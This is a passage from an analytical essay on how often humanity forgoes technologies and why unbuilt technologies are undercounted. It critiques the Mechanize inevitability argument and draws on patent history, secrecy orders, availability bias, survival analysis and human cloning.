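Here the rate rises as the class gets wider, whereas in the table of invented denominators it fell. It rises because each state without weapons that is added to this table counts as an abstainer, whether or not it ever wanted them. If only the 21 states that explored the idea and stopped short are counted in the numerator, the share falls from 68 per cent of those that explored it to 11 per cent of all states. Even the 21 overstate restraint, since some of these states didn't stop by choice. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, for instance.

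The 74 per cent in the row for states with power stations partly reflects decades of non-proliferation policy, so it would be a poor guide to a technology that nobody was policing. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* describes two ways in which an energy programme makes a weapons programme less likely. Outsiders are more likely to detect a parallel weapons programme and press the state to stop, and sanctions are more costly to the state. Both effects arise largely because governments feared proliferation and acted against it.

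A government that wants to know whether a rival's new weapons programme will succeed should start near the top of the table. None of the rows can be used to determine whether humanity will forgo a weapon altogether, because the weapon will exist if even one builder makes it.

### The argument from irreplaceable technologies

The narrowest class matters most in the essay by the founders of Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that inventions have to arrive in a certain order because technologies depend on each other. Nobody can invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. They argue that once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, often in several places at once. Societies without any contact also develop similar technologies. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed irrigation, street grids, currency and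 the concept of zero independently of Europe. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that physical constraints and economic incentives lead people to it.

They then consider two apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams work about as well for nearly the same price. They set cloning aside because its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear. They think the true test is a technology whose capabilities nothing else can replace, and their main example is nuclear weapons. They also cite the printing press, which Catholic monarchies tried to control through licensing and censorship, as well as Britain's industrial machinery and American encryption. From these cases they conclude that nobody can prevent a technology with a quick, overwhelming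 advantage.

The last step of the argument applies this to AI. Machines could in principle perform any task, so a country that declined to adopt advanced AI would fall far behind. Barnett and colleagues expect systems that fully replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them, because assisted work still needs a person.

The four examples of failed control are weaker evidence than they seem, because in each case someone who had a technology was trying to limit other people's use of it. Britain used industrial machinery and wanted to keep it from foreigners. The American government used encryption, the monarchies licensed presses, and the states that led the fight against proliferation had nuclear weapons of their own. These attempts are evidence about how well a government can keep a technology to itself, rather than about restraint, where the actor goes without it.

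### Is the exclusion of nuclear power fair?

A condition that removes a counterexample can be legitimate. A doctor who says that a drug cures bacterial infections can fairly set aside a patient who had a virus. The legitimacy of a condition depends on whether there is an independent reason for it, whether someone could apply it without knowing how the case turned out, and whether its author also applies it to favourable cases.

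The substitutes condition does well on the first point. Going without something is easier when there is a good alternative, and that idea was familiar long before anyone argued about nuclear power. Sandberg, using a different and wider set of examples, also finds that bans tend to fail when people have strong incentives to get the technology. He thinks the restrictions on human cloning held simply because so few people wanted it.

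Applying the condition in advance is harder because the essay gives no threshold for how good or cheap a substitute must be. The answer for nuclear power also depends on the date and on whether the alternative is coal or gas, as in AI Impacts' estimates.

Drago adds that people can create substitutes on purpose. He argues that fossil fuels had no good replacement for a long time, and that renewable energy became competitive because governments and investors supported it through years when it wasn't. If so, a technology can stop being irreplaceable because people decided to develop a substitute. Excluding it from the denominator because it now has a substitute would hide the kind of deliberate choice that the essay says can't change the outcome.

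The essay is least convincing when the same condition is applied to its own examples. For West Germany or Japan, American protection was a partial substitute for a national bomb. If substitutes disqualify a case, many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes no longer count, but the essay can then no longer claim that nuclear weapons are irreplaceable for everyone. The evidence for convergence has a similar problem, because jet engines, one of the essay's examples of near-simultaneous invention, had piston engines as a substitute, at least at first. Barnett and colleagues could avoid the inconsistency by counting capabilities throughout, as Bostrom's conjecture does. But they open by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same *technologies*, in roughly the same way, which is a much stronger claim than that it will find some way of generating electricity.

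Drago's main complaint is that the position is unfalsifiable. On his reading, anything possible but undeveloped must not have been decisively important, so what people built determines what counts as important. He overstates this slightly, since a technology that experts at the time thought decisive, but that nobody built for a long period, would count against the claim. But the essay names no such test, and it introduces the conditions about substitutes and speed just when it needs to deal with nuclear power and cloning. The condition is reasonable, but Barnett and colleagues apply it selectively and after the fact.

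Other replies mostly contest different parts of the argument. *Water Above the Ocean* takes a more technologically determinist view than most people do, holding that the way a society produces things substantially predicts what the society is like. This claim is about the effects of adopted technologies, and it could be true even if people often refused others. *Human agency at stake* discusses an earlier reply, which holds that a few events have outsized effects and that technological paths diverge. If paths do diverge, a list of decisive technologies drawn from our own history will leave out those that other histories would have produced.

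Maas made a related criticism in 2026, in *No True Scotland*, though he doesn't mention Mechanize or the substitutes condition. He objects to dismissing unusual technological choices because the societies that made them weren't "true" technological civilisations. He considers five possible criteria, including monumental building, resilience against rivals and closeness to the industrial revolution, and finds none of them defensible. If civilisations are by definition the societies that developed certain technologies, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them. Closeness to the industrial revolution doesn't work either, because historians disagree about what caused it. If cheap coal was the main cause, only a society's mining choices matter, but if it was the exchange of ideas, printing matters much more.

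Defining the class of decisive technologies involves the same circularity if the main sign that a technology was decisive is that nobody managed to stop it. Maas recommends including societies by default and then weighing each case on its merits, while granting that we may learn more from recent and similar societies. This is good advice for collecting examples but less helpful for estimating a base rate, because every case a researcher includes changes the percentage, and weighing cases on their merits again requires deciding which ones resemble the case at hand.

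### The best case for a narrow class

The narrow class has the advantage of relevance. A study of how often dieters resist cake shouldn't count people who dislike cake. Sandberg's examples of restriction include Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted from 1886 to 1949 and owed much to dairy lobbying, and the successful campaign to keep high-quality digital tape recorders from consumers. A forecaster can learn little from either about a technology that would transform a country's economy or army.

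To defend the class properly, a researcher could replace the yes-or-no condition with an estimate of how much better off an actor would be with the technology than with the best available alternative. Nuclear power would then have a value instead of being excluded, and the value could differ between countries and decades. The estimates would have to be made before the outcome, or at least by people who didn't know it, and technologies that were built would have to pass the same test.

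Sandberg's patterns suggest that advantage alone still wouldn't be enough. He finds that bans can also work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. A ban might therefore be more likely to work on a technology that needs an enrichment plant than on an equally tempting one that needs only a laptop.

Any class this narrow will also be small. Suppose the four Mechanize examples all belong in it and that people forwent none of them. Even if people forwent 53 per cent of the technologies in the class, a random sample of four would include no forgone technologies about one time in twenty. For a random sample of 20, the corresponding figure is 14 per cent. But Barnett and colleagues chose their four examples to illustrate failures of restraint, so the examples can't rule out even rates above 53 per cent.

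## Why do unbuilt technologies drop out of the record?

A fair sample to replace the four Mechanize examples would be hard to find, because an unbuilt technology can be missed at any of six stages. Perhaps nobody thinks of it. If somebody does, they may never write it down, or may keep the record secret. A record that isn't secret may be destroyed or thrown away. If it survives, historians may ignore it, and even if they describe the case, someone listing examples may not think of it.

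Modest losses at each stage compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers, officials and scientists think of 1,000 technologies and decide against all of them. They put 40 per cent in writing, 80 per cent of those papers are open to researchers, half of the open papers survive, historians write about a fifth of the survivors, and a list-maker remembers a quarter of those cases. The list will have eight entries, so the recording probability, which is the chance that a case gets into the record or list under study, is 0.8 per cent. Researchers have made measurements at several of these stages, but usually for inventions that somebody did make, which are a guide to unbuilt technologies only by analogy.

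### Ideas that nobody has, or nobody writes down

Nobody can survey people about ideas they never had. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, interviewed American academics about research they had avoided, and concede that their subjects could not tell them about "unknown unknowns". Hindsight reveals a few of these missed ideas, such as the flying shuttle. Most definitions don't count them as forgone technologies, but an earlier decision can be why nobody had the idea. If scientists decide to avoid a field, it will produce fewer proposals for new machines, and nobody will trace the missing proposals back to that decision.

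Ideas that people had and dropped are easier to study, at least while those people are alive. In 2002 and 2003, Kempner interviewed researchers about knowledge "too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce", and the journal *Science* published a first, short account in 2005. For most disciplines, Kempner's team drew names at random from the ten top-ranked American universities. Of the 95 people approached, 41 gave an interview: ten sociologists, nine microbiologists, nine drug and alcohol researchers, six neuroscientists, six industrial psychologists and one computer scientist.

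Of the respondents, 39 per cent said that they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue or publish research because it conflicted in some way with their discipline's accepted dogmas. CBS News reported that half of the 41 respondents felt constrained by formal limits, and that more felt affected by informal or unspoken rules. According to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, 42 per cent described public censure of their own work.

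In an interview, one drug researcher described something close to a case of technological restraint. The researcher thought that giving cocaine-dependent patients a voucher for each clean urine sample worked very well as a treatment. Whenever the idea came up at work, the group decided it was impractical because they expected the American public to dislike paying addicts to stay clean. Nobody outside the group had complained. Without the interview, a historian would have had little chance of learning that the group had considered the treatment.

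Kempner's 39 per cent is a rate for research, much of which had no product at the end of it, rather than for technologies, and only one respondent worked in computing. The figure also counts colleagues' actions along with respondents' own, and unpublished results along with studies that were never started. The sample consisted of successful academics who were current faculty, so it would tend to miss people who had left. One respondent described a colleague who left the field after a state agency withdrew the money for his study of controlled drinking.

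*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) gives firmer figures on how scientists responded to a single controversy. In 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Four were for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes, but a list of more than 250 other suspect grants then reached the agency, apparently by accident. The agency defended every grant and nobody lost funding. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those who replied, 17 per cent had dropped a study or decided not to renew one, and another 7 per cent had reframed their work to make it less sensitive. Four people had changed jobs or left the country.

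About half of the scientists had also removed "red flag" words from later applications. One now wrote about "women at risk" instead of sex workers. Renaming makes a project hard to find even though the paperwork survives, because a historian who searches the grants database for the obvious terms will miss it. Some of the scientists complained about this problem. Kempner had no comparison group, so a few of the abandoned studies might have been dropped anyway, and the 80 people who didn't reply may have reacted less strongly than those who did.

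### Inventions without patents

The obvious written record of technologies is the patent register, which Youn and colleagues used to count combinations of technologies. Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, measured how much it leaves out by using the 1851 Crystal Palace Exhibition in London, which displayed new products and processes whether or not they had patents. Local commissions across Britain selected exhibits for novelty and usefulness. Moser checked all 6,377 British and 550 American exhibits. The British catalogue marked the patented exhibits, and for the American ones she searched patent records for matching names and descriptions.

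Only 11 per cent of the British exhibits and 15 per cent of the American ones had patents. Moser (2012), in *Innovation without Patents*, repeats the British result in a study of more than 8,000 innovations. The rates differed greatly between industries:

| British exhibits, 1851 | Share patented | Share patented among prize-winners |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and metallurgy | 5% | 5% |
| Chemicals | 5% | 8% |
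| Textiles | 7% | 9% |
| Food processing | 8% | 10% |
| Agricultural machinery | 20% | 41% |
| Engines | 25% | 39% |
| Manufacturing machinery | 30% | 47% |
| **All industries** | **11%** | **16%** |

Moser argues that inventors patented what they couldn't keep secret. Isaac Singer took only 11 days to figure out how a rival's sewing machine worked, while European dyers failed for centuries to copy the bright madder red of the Indus Valley. Chemists began to patent more after the periodic table of 1869 made chemicals easier to analyse. None of the American chemical exhibits had a patent in 1851, but 16 per cent did by 1893. Cost seems to have mattered less. A British patent could cost about sixty times as much as an American one, yet the two countries' overall patenting rates were only four percentage points apart.

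So the patent register omits most of these inventions, and omits chemicals far more often than machines. If anything, the exhibition data overstate how often inventions were patented, since inventors who relied on secrecy had a reason not to exhibit.

The inventions in Moser's data all worked, and their owners wanted customers. Someone who drops an idea has even less reason to patent it, so the patent register probably misses a larger share of unbuilt technologies than of built ones, although we can't estimate how much larger from Moser's data.

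Patents complicate this answer, because people can patent a thing without making it. In "Invention", a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton points out that only a small proportion of patents ever come into use, and that owners keep 10 per cent or fewer in force for the full term. The patent register is therefore one of the few places with records of many unbuilt machines. But a patent does not record why nobody built the machine. In most cases, presumably, nobody expected to make money from it.

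### Secret papers

In July 1940 the US Congress authorised the Patent Office to order applicants to keep an invention secret for as long as its disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the number of wartime orders at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 applications. At the height of the war, more than half of all applications became secret in the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Gross used the records of three wartime agencies to trace 8,475 of the secret applications. By 1979 the Patent Office had granted patents on 6,353 of them. The other 2,122 were either abandoned or still secret.

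Many of those 2,122 applications, a quarter of the total, might have come to nothing even without secrecy, as many ordinary applications do. Officials considered roughly 19,000 other applications for secrecy and decided against it, and 13,131 of those (about 69 per cent) became patents, compared with 75 per cent of the secret applications. The comparison is not exact, because later inventors cited the secret patents more often than others, so the secret applications may have been stronger to begin with. Most of the delays were also short. Of the secret applications that eventually became patents, 93 per cent had done so by 1950.

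While the secrecy orders lasted, though, they could make an invention look like one that nobody had pursued. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. About a tenth of the stems from ordinary patents turned up. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but in the 1949 edition the two groups did not differ significantly. Someone who used the 1944 catalogue as a list of what chemists had made would have missed secret inventions that existed on paper and possibly in the laboratory.

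The more lasting gap is in the inventions that should have followed. Companies that received secrecy orders at high rates were less likely to patent in the affected fields until at least 1960. Later patents also cited inventions less often if they had been secret for long periods, which Gross attributes to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. This is probably the nearest thing to a measurement of technologies that nobody thought of because potential inventors could not read the work they would have built on. Gross can't rule out that companies only patented less, rather than invented less, but the effect was strongest among small firms, which suggests to him that they cut back on research.

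The wartime patents are an optimistic guide to how secret papers fare in general. Their owners had filed them with a public office, which cancelled nearly all the orders at a stroke in November 1945. By the end of that year fewer than 800 were still in force. A defence ministry has no comparable reason to release the weapon designs that it turned down, and a company can keep its rejected products to itself indefinitely. (Secrecy can also create false cases of restraint, when a state has only appeared to give something up.)

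### Lost papers and lost objects

In 2011 the writer Kevin Kelly claimed that no species of technology had ever gone globally extinct. Maas examined the claim in *Technically Lost*, a post on his blog criticalmaas, and came surprisingly close to agreeing with it. He distinguished five things that people can lose: the objects themselves, the knowledge that they existed, the method of making them, an understanding of their purpose, and the industrial capacity to produce them.

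Maas finds that most of the famous lost technologies are not genuine losses. Some, such as Archimedes' solar heat ray, never existed, and others merely went out of fashion. Later societies rediscovered several, including Mesoamerican rubber. The recipes for a few, like the Byzantine weapon called Greek fire, are still missing, but modern substitutes work at least as well. His examples of genuine loss include Segato's technique for petrifying corpses and the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music. Maas finds the list of genuine losses surprisingly short, and infers that once people have made something and remember having made it, others can usually make it again.

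That inference covers only technologies that somebody remembers. Maas adds a final category, "dark matter", for technologies that nobody today knows were ever in use, so he cannot list what belongs in it. One former member is the sophisticated printing industry of the medieval Middle East, which used cast tin plates from the ninth to the fourteenth century and which scholars discovered only recently. Before that discovery, a list of lost technologies would have omitted it and looked just as complete.

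Objects can be evidence of past technologies only if they last. In *No True Scotland*, Maas borrows the historian Benjamin Breen's example of the wooden towers that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century. The towers stood 400 to 700 feet tall. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and they burned down completely. A stone tower would have left a ruin. Breen concludes that the historical record is the part that resisted fire, left over from something much bigger.

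A technology that was never built leaves paper records at best, and paper survives poorly over long periods. Maas cites an estimate that 98 or 99 per cent of ancient Greek and Roman literature has disappeared. Moser mentions a fire at the US Patent Office that destroyed every record from before 1836. Modern institutions lose records too. NASA was short of tape and probably recorded over the original high-quality tapes of the first moon landing.

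A technology can be forgone only if it was possible, and even a complete set of design documents may not settle whether it was. When NASA returned in 2013 to the F-1, the engine that had powered its moon rocket, all the original design documents were still on file. Engineers nevertheless had to redesign almost the whole engine, because its makers had developed it through trial and error and had built each one by hand, with quirks that nobody wrote down. For a design that was never built, historians have documents with the same kind of gaps and no physical example to examine.

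Reinvention also hides cases. Maas quotes the historian Beatrice Heuser, who notes that people first used submarines in 1776 and independently reinvented them in 1797 and 1879. If a government had instead refused the submarine in 1776 and everyone had forgotten the proposal, the later inventor would seem to have been the first, and decades of restraint would look like decades when nobody had thought of it.

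### What historians write about

Even when papers survive, historians may not read them. Edgerton complains that instead of a history of invention we have "histories of the invention of only some of the technologies which were later successful". Within that group, he argues, writers have favoured a few glamorous fields, such as organic chemistry and electricity in the nineteenth century, nuclear physics before 1950, and molecular biology since. They have paid less attention to academic engineering and to unfashionable industries where invention continued. Engineers kept trying to improve the steam locomotive, for example, for decades after the Second World War. Edgerton also mentions the "Oxtrike", an improved cycle rickshaw that an Oxford engineer designed for small workshops in poor countries, where it never spread very far.

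He argues from examples and doesn't count how many books deal with successes and how many with failures, so the size of the preference is unknown. The preference is also less complete than it once was. Historians held a symposium on failed innovations in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1992, and the sociologist Bruno Latour wrote a book, *Aramis*, about an automated transport system for Paris that its backers abandoned in 1987. Mom's research on the electric car belongs to the same literature. King's account of the British death-dust programme shows that archives can also support a history of a refused weapon, if officials kept minutes.

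But this work tends to start from projects that had prototypes, budgets and public disputes, and it includes many that ended because they lacked money or customers. It would be unlikely to cover the drug researchers' voucher scheme. Businesses do not usually publish lists of the projects they have abandoned, although their cost figures sometimes include those projects as a group. Edgerton cites an estimate that each approved new drug costs about $400 million to develop, which includes spending on drugs that companies stopped working on. A historian can infer from this estimate that companies abandoned many drugs, but not which ones.

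### What comes to mind

Maas's argument that forgone technologies are undercounted is mainly about memory. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he says that frightening new weapons and the visible failures of arms control stand out in memory, while proposals that nobody built tend to end up as "obscure footnotes". People who judge from the cases they remember will therefore underestimate how common restraint was.

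The underlying habit is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind (Tversky and Kahneman, *Availability*, 1973). This often gives the right answer because common things are generally easier to recall, but other things, such as fame, also affect recall. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, in which the 19 people of one sex were famous and the 20 of the other sex were less well known. When asked whether the list had contained more men or more women, they tended to choose the sex with the famous names, which was the smaller group.

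A 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, summarised in *Availability* on Read the Sequences, found similar errors about causes of death. People thought murder was more common than suicide, though suicide was twice as frequent. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about sixteen times as many.

Neither experiment involved technologies, and Maas doesn't measure how well people remember them. Interviews by Kempner and colleagues offer weak evidence for his view. When the interviewers asked scientists for a prominent example of forbidden knowledge, the most frequent answers included Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, Laud Humphreys's study of anonymous sex in a public bathroom, and *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and inequality. All three are completed research, which is striking given that the question was about knowledge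 too dangerous to produce, although asking for a prominent example invited such answers.

Dramatic cases are easy to remember, and successful restraint can be dramatic too. Sandberg notes that discussions of successful bans often cite China's ban on overseas trade, usually dated from 1371 to 1727, and the Ottoman ban on printing, from 1423 to 1727. He considers both highly debatable. The Chinese policy was meant to stop piracy and insurgency, and its purpose and severity changed over the centuries. There is little evidence that the Ottomans ever banned printing comprehensively, and the story may owe more to Europeans who wanted to explain why the empire seemed backward. Maas's own list includes the doubtful Tokugawa firearms ban. A list compiled from memory could easily include all three and omit hundreds of less dramatic refusals that did happen.

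Treaties and campaigns also make a case easier to remember. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, and the ban came into force in 1998. The Red Cross celebrated it as the first ban on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle since 1868, when states banned exploding bullets. The case has a date, a legal text and an organisation with reason to commemorate it, whereas Teller's 10-gigaton bomb has none of these.

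In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that whether a weapon attracts a campaign depends heavily on whether a few well-connected organisations take up the issue, and that they choose issues based partly on their relations with one another, as well as on the harm involved. If she is right, the weapons that campaigns targeted, which are also the best documented, are a poor sample of all the weapons that governments have considered and dropped.

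### Choosing cases by their outcome

A researcher can also deliberately leave out cases by collecting only those with a certain outcome. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable (the outcome). In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three well-known studies from comparative politics, using cases chosen without regard to the outcome. Each time, the new cases led to a different conclusion.

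Here is how it could happen with restraint, using invented numbers for 50 technologies:

| | Forgone | Built | Share forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public was alarmed | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| The public was not alarmed | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The public was alarmed about eight of the ten forgone technologies and 32 of the 40 built ones, so across all 50 cases alarm is unrelated to the outcome. An optimist who studies only the forgone technologies may conclude that alarm stops technologies, while a pessimist who studies only the built ones may conclude that it is useless or even counterproductive. Both would have described their cases accurately, and reading more about each case would not have corrected either of them.

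Six years later, David Collier and James Mahoney reviewed the debate in *Insights and Pitfalls*. They agree that scholars who write detailed case studies should worry about selection bias, even if they don't care whether their findings apply elsewhere. They also note that the discussion sometimes stalls over what the dependent variable is. Anyone collecting cases of forgone technologies has that problem from the start, because people define "forgone" so differently.

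Sandberg bases his conclusions about when bans work on failed bans as well as successful ones, so he avoids the crudest version of the mistake. But nearly all of his cases involve an attempt to ban or restrict a technology, so his method would miss an invention that its inventor quietly dropped.

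## When does "not yet built" become "forgone"?

Sorting technologies into "built" and "forgone" assumes that each has reached its final state, but someone may still build a technology counted as forgone. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. It remained mostly unbuilt until 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A historian writing in 1990 would have had more than 160 years of evidence that people had forgone the machine.

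### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that continued research will eventually provide every important basic capability that technology could offer within physical laws and material constraints. If this technological completion conjecture is right, much restraint will turn out to be delay.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How someone pours the sand determines where it piles up first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. Researchers might reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general advances might make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If so, a ban could delay an important capability but not prevent it permanently.

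The conjecture leaves more room for restraint than this suggests. It covers capabilities, so it would have held even if nobody had ever built Babbage's machine, because the world had programmable electronic computers long before 1991. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it. Every country could know how to make some weapon without any country ever making it.

He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach, however long people try. Or an important capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though they continue other research. The second possibility includes permanent restraint, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that permanent restraint can't happen is assuming their conclusion.

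In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a position between Bostrom's and the view that history could have gone almost anywhere. He argues that the space of possible technologies is very large, that inventors explore it haphazardly, and that technologies with an early lead tend to keep it. Policy can therefore strongly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies. But he suspects that the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually, partly because the useful regions of that space may be small and because people can discover the same regularities in nature by many paths.

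### Can anything count against "eventually"?

A claim that people will eventually build a technology has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it. Someone could refute the opposite claim, that people will never build it, at any time by building it, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Over time, the record can therefore show more and more predictions of permanent restraint that turned out wrong, but never a prediction of eventual building that did, even if permanent restraint is common.

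Indirect evidence is still possible. Whether a technology stays unbuilt depends on how likely somebody is to build it in a given year, and on whether that chance shrinks. With a steady chance of 1 per cent a year, a technology has a 37 per cent chance of staying unbuilt for a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of staying unbuilt for 500 years, so somebody will eventually build it. If the chance is instead 10 per cent in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, the probability that nobody ever builds the technology is about 81 per cent, even though research continues and the chance never reaches zero.

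Bostrom in effect argues that the chance won't shrink in this way, because neglected routes become easier. The strongest evidence against him would be a technology that kept getting easier to build while fewer and fewer people tried.

Few practical decisions depend on whether a technology will ever be built. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that even if people were bound to develop every technology, timing and order would matter, because a protective technology might arrive before the destructive one it guards against. A legislature concerned with the next three decades can ask what share of technologies remain unbuilt 30 years after becoming feasible, which researchers can estimate, at least in principle.

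### Counting unfinished cases

A censored case is a technology that is unbuilt when observation ends but may still be built later. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The researchers know that these patients survived until the trial ended, but not how much longer they will live.

In a hypothetical set of ten technologies, people built three of them 5, 10 and 30 years after they became feasible. The other seven were still unbuilt when researchers last observed them, at 8, 12, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 50 years. A simple count classes 70 per cent as forgone. It treats a technology unbuilt after 8 years the same as one unbuilt after 50, even though two of the three built technologies took longer than 8 years.

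Dropping the young cases doesn't solve the problem. The researchers know the status at 30 years of only five technologies, the three that were built and the two that were still unbuilt when last observed at 40 and 50 years. The unbuilt share is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. This method tends to underestimate that share, because a recent technology is counted only if somebody built it quickly.

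The standard solution, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, uses each case for as long as it was observed. Each time somebody builds a technology, the researcher calculates what fraction of the technologies that were unbuilt and still under observation just beforehand stayed unbuilt.

| Years since feasible | Unbuilt and under observation | Built | Fraction still unbuilt | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
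| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 53% |

Eight technologies remain by year 10, because somebody built one in year 5 and observation of another ended in year 8. Four more drop out between years 12 and 25, which leaves three at year 30. The estimated share still unbuilt after 30 years is 0.9 × 7/8 × 2/3, or about 53 per cent.

The 53 per cent estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few cases. If nobody had built anything in year 30, it would be 79 per cent, and if people had built two technologies that year instead of one, it would be 26 per cent. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error gives a range from 7 to 98 per cent. The data end at year 50, so they can't show how many of the technologies people will eventually build. The estimate also covers technologies unbuilt for any reason, including cost and neglect.

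The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to the outcome. In this example, the five technologies that dropped out before year 30 must have been about as likely to be built afterwards as the ones that researchers continued to observe. That is reasonable if observation ended only because the researchers had reached the present day, and if newer technologies resemble older ones. But if historians stop following a technology once interest in it has died, the technologies that drop out are less likely to be built, and the true share unbuilt is above 53 per cent. If a project drops out because a government classifies it when it is about to work, the true share is below 53 per cent.

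The true share unbuilt at year 30 was between 20 per cent, if people had built all five by then, and 70 per cent, if they had built none. The simple count is therefore the highest estimate of restraint that these data allow.

### When does the wait begin?

Real technologies don't come with a date of feasibility. Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* measures the delay only from the point when an invention is both technically possible and sellable at a price somebody will pay. Technical possibility includes the underlying science, components, materials and manufacturing methods, and a prototype that breaks down too often doesn't qualify.

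Crawford expects a wait even after that, because inventors need time to get the idea, find money and work through failures. He isn't surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for one before then. More than 50 years passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's. A researcher who calls any technology forgone if it is still unbuilt after 50 years would therefore apply a much stricter standard to the eighteenth century than to the twenty-first.

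A wait can also seem long because we start counting too early. Crawford used to wonder why navies didn't send messages with flags until the late 1700s, since the technology is so simple. Then he read that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out distant flags, so the wait began much later than he had assumed.

The market condition can make restraint hard to detect. Crawford lists taboos among the things that lengthen a wait, but a strong enough taboo could also leave a technology without customers. The wait would then never begin under his rule, and the technology would look like one that nobody wanted.

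### Human cloning

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their claim that bans only delay technologies. But they point out that cloning pays off slowly and has been feasible for only about one human generation. They argue that one generation of abstention is weak evidence of whether humanity could resist something with large and immediate benefits.

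Even one generation may be too short a wait before calling a technology forgone. In *Human reproductive cloning*, Greely (2020) recounts how slowly cloning developed after February 1997, when news broke of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dolly's makers had failed about 250 times. A South Korean team reported cloned human embryos in 2004, but the work was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon, which used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its research, produced genuine ones in 2013. In January 2018 a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys, after about 80 cloned embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births.

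The wait could therefore begin in 1997, 2013 or 2018. The table shows the probability that a technology would still be unbuilt in December 2026 if the chance of someone building it were the same every year.

| Wait begins with | Full years | 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1997 | 29 | 75% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Cloned human embryos, 2013 | 13 | 88% | 51% | 5% |
| Cloned monkeys, 2018 | 8 | 92% | 66% | 17% |

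Barnett and colleagues don't expect people to be in much hurry to pursue cloning, so the 1 per cent column is probably closest to their view. In that column, the absence of clones is unsurprising whichever date we pick, and they are right that it is very weak evidence against the claim that cloning will eventually happen.

But if a generation is too short to show that humanity can resist cloning, it is also too short to show that cloning is inevitable, so nobody can yet count it as merely delayed. The case is also hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. The essay's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained about two years after enough computing power became available. If cloning had a 20 per cent chance of happening each year from 2013, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no clones by now.

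The starting date could be later still, or may not have arrived. Futurism's *Meat Space* notes that scientists have cloned primates only from fetal cells, while Dolly was cloned from an adult, so nobody has shown that a grown primate can be copied. Safety is another obstacle. The National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) warned that many defects in cloned animals arise late in pregnancy or after birth. If cloning is still too dangerous to be practical, the wait hasn't begun by Crawford's standard.

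Greely's most interesting evidence is that people stopped announcing plans to clone humans. In the years after Dolly, several people said they would do it. Two doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither ever announced a birth. Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlian religious movement, claimed a first baby in December 2002 and 14 by 2004, but it refused independent tests and few people believed it. By 2020, Greely knew of nobody who even said they intended to clone a person, although cloning had become much easier.

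Human cloning has been getting easier while fewer people try it, a pattern that would count against inevitability. Greely calls it a real mystery. Changes in the law don't explain it, because the laws had hardly changed in two decades and many countries had never banned cloning. The United Nations declaration against cloning (The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning*) isn't legally binding. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning* page lists no federal ban in the United States, though several states and dozens of countries prohibit cloning.

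Sandberg's explanation, low demand, may be partly right, but Greely doubts that demand disappeared, since there are still grieving parents and self-absorbed billionaires. Other technologies have removed some of the reasons for cloning. Doctors who want stem cells that match a patient can now make them from skin cells, without eggs or embryos, and anyone hoping to design a child may find gene editing more attractive than cloning.

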